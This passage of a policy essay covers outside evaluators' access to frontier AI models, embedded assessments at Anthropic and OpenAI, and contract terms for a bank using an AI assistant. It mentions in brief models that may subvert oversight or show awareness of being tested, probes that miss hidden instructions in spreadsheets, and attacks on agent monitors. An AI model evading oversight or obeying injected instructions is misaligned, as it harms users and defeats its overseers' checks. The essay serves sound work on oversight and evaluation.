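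Article 53 instead entitles companies that build on a model to documentation of its capabilities and limitations. (The Act would probably treat the bank as the provider of its own AI system, because the bank builds the assistant and offers it under its own name.) The model's provider could include a probe's error rates in that documentation, but the Act doesn't require it to have a probe.

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is more specific about model internals. Providers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators' "adequate access" includes written reasoning and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Apollo Research reads this appendix as covering a provider's in-house evaluators. Appendix 3.5 also requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one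 already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched and found nobody suitable.

It is less clear how much access those outsiders should get. Charnock and colleagues apply parts of Appendix 3.4 to them too, including the 20 business days, but treat black-box access as the minimum and access to activations as beyond the current state of the art. On that reading, a provider could comply without letting an outsider query a feature. Apollo wants official guidelines to define state-of-the-art access under Appendix 3.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, Measure 3.5, a separate provision on monitoring after release, mentions written reasoning and model versions with the fewest safeguards.

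California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to activations. Illinois goes further on auditing with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

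A European bank may have a stronger claim under financial law. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the contract to let the bank monitor the supplier's performance, and to let the bank, its auditor and the supervisor inspect the supplier. The bank could use these rights to negotiate for an audit endpoint, but it would have a harder time arguing that monitoring performance entitles it to a score the provider doesn't already compute.

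### The assessors who moved in during autumn 2026

The deepest outside access so far has come from voluntary agreements. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic moved first. In March, it let one METR employee spend three weeks attacking some of its systems for monitoring AI agents, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access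 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its findings and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows.

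On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each agreement has its own scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

| Assessor | What it inspects | Who reads the findings | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's models and safety practices, with employee-like access | Anthropic and the public | Anthropic, though METR can say so |
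| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI and the public, in two reports | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitors is planned | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI |
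| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | The public, for released models only; a board committee gets everything | OpenAI, though Transluce can say if it mattered |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Under a restriction quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

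*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce gets six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and their raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment and can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see those results.

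Goodfire's assessment is the one based on activations and features, and its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. This makes sense for fixing problems during training, but it does little to help outsiders understand what the features show unless Goodfire publishes enough for them to judge.

### Critics of the arrangements

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive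 conversation, which will discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz accepts that the partners are credible and the investigations valuable, but concludes that the terms don't meet the pledge, which seems fair. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027, which will show whether the narrow terms were a starting point.

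Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no power that Anthropic can't withdraw. The last objection also applies to OpenAI's assessors. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. A bank's risk officer should therefore treat these reports as useful evidence, but not as a substitute for an authority with legal powers.

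Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that financial auditors check companies' claims against settled standards, but the science of how people could lose control of AI has none yet. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop these standards if the evidence stays private and the public sees only an evaluator's opinion. METR's heavily redacted report is an example of this problem in practice. Providers have a weaker reason to withhold statistics about a probe, such as its error rates on each kind of document, because these reveal little about how a company trains its models.

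### Giving outsiders the same access as insiders

Apollo and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, propose a rule of *access parity*. If a company's own evaluators used a particular kind of access, outside evaluators should get something functionally equivalent, unless the company can show that this access is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. For example, an outside evaluator could repeat Anthropic's experiment of suppressing a model's awareness of being tested through an endpoint, without receiving the vectors Anthropic used.

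The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows far more than outsiders about what its internal tools can do. It also answers the objection that outsiders ask for too much, since the company has already built the tool and found it worth using. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and they want the company to give reasons whenever it refuses access.

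However, parity can reward neglect, because a company that builds a probe for evaluation awareness takes on a new obligation to outsiders, which it could avoid by never building one. Regulators could prevent this by combining parity with a minimum level of access. Apollo's minimum consists of raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and activations.

Providers object for security and confidentiality reasons. Anthropic says some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May, including an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. If METR had been storing raw activations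 or model weights, the same mistakes could have been far more serious.

This is a good reason to keep the data on the provider's machines, but a poor reason to refuse access altogether. On-site work allows stronger physical security than remote testing, though Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that visitors may come across secrets unrelated to their assessment. They suggest supervision, physical separation from other projects and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. A provider that cites security should have to say which of these measures would be insufficient and why.

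### Why inspections can't replace live signals

Suppose METR finds that a provider's probe misses a third of the instructions hidden in spreadsheets. The provider can retrain the probe, and the bank can stop accepting spreadsheets in the meantime. But METR can't stop a particular transfer, because it isn't watching the bank's traffic and its report may take months. The bank can use the live score to stop the transfer, but it can't learn from that score that the probe has a weakness with spreadsheets.

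Inspectors also look at things that a score attached to a reply could not measure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Risk also depends on whether a company's monitors cover all its agents and how staff respond to alarms. METR therefore assessed whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, using their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored AI. The companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company has just released a model.

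Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They use "continuous" to mean that the evaluators stay in the building, so even these assessments would be far too slow for a gateway. Inspections and live signals can still complement each other. Inspectors can check that a probe ran and measure what it misses, and the bank's confirmed incidents can show them where to look. None of the agreements announced in autumn 2026 provides for that exchange, so the bank reads the same public report as everyone else.

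### Users' privacy

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a risk score linked to an identifiable customer is personal data, even if the score is wrong. A self-harm score would probably count as health data, which has stricter rules. A bank that receives these scores must have a lawful reason to collect each one, tell customers about it and avoid collecting more than it needs. It should therefore subscribe only to scores it would act on. If it receives self-harm scores with every loan enquiry and ignores them, it takes on a serious duty for no benefit.

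The bank would normally decide why the data is processed, while the provider follows the bank's instructions. If the provider also uses the scores to improve its probes, it is pursuing its own purpose and takes on full legal responsibility for that use. The question of who is legally responsible also arises when the provider shows customers' conversations to embedded assessors. Auditors can often avoid it by using invented conversations or ones customers have agreed to share.

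Sending a score may also make the provider partly responsible for what the recipient does with it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it and the effect on the person is significant. A ten-minute delay to one transfer is unlikely to qualify, but closing someone's account might. Review by an employee helps only if the employee has enough information to disagree with the score and sometimes does.

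Privacy can also conflict with verification. Customers are safest if the provider deletes each conversation immediately, but then no inspector can replay it. The bank could instead keep an encrypted copy of the conversation, while the provider keeps only its hash and the signed score. If an inspector selects that request, the bank supplies the text and the inspector uses the hash to check that nobody has altered it. The provider would still need to keep any hidden instructions and reasoning, or return them to the bank encrypted.

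### What the contract should say

The law doesn't entitle the bank to live signals, so its rights to them depend on the contract. The contract should name each score, the models it covers and how often it must arrive on time. If the provider promises a completed score within 300 milliseconds for 99.9% of tool calls, and the assistant makes a million calls a month, up to 1,000 of them could have no score by the deadline. The bank has to decide whether its staff can handle that many held transfers.

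The provider should give notice before it changes a probe, for example 30 days in which the old and new probes run side by side so that the bank can reset its thresholds. The provider will want an exception for urgent fixes, which is reasonable if it gives notice the same day. The bank should also be able to end the contract without penalty if the provider withdraws a signal, as Google did with token probabilities on its newer models.

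A broad confidentiality clause could stop the bank from showing its supervisor the score that led it to hold a customer's money. The contract should let the bank pass scores and their records to its auditor, its supervisor and a court. In return, the bank would agree to hide live scores from users, not to use the signals to train a competing model, and to delete the signals on a fixed schedule.

The bank should choose the auditor. The provider could object only on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, and would have to explain why. It could redact secrets but not findings that are merely unfavourable, as in Apollo's autumn agreement. The auditor could publish what it requested and what the provider refused, as Transluce will under its own autumn agreement. The bank's supervisor should get the unredacted report, which none of the published agreements provides for.

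A medium-sized bank has little chance of negotiating all this with a company that has a billion users. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest template contracts so that evaluators and developers don't have to draft each agreement from scratch, and banks could write their own templates through a trade association. They could also share the cost of one auditor, who would see incidents from all of them. Supervisors could help by stating which of these terms they expect to find when they examine a bank that lets an AI assistant move money.
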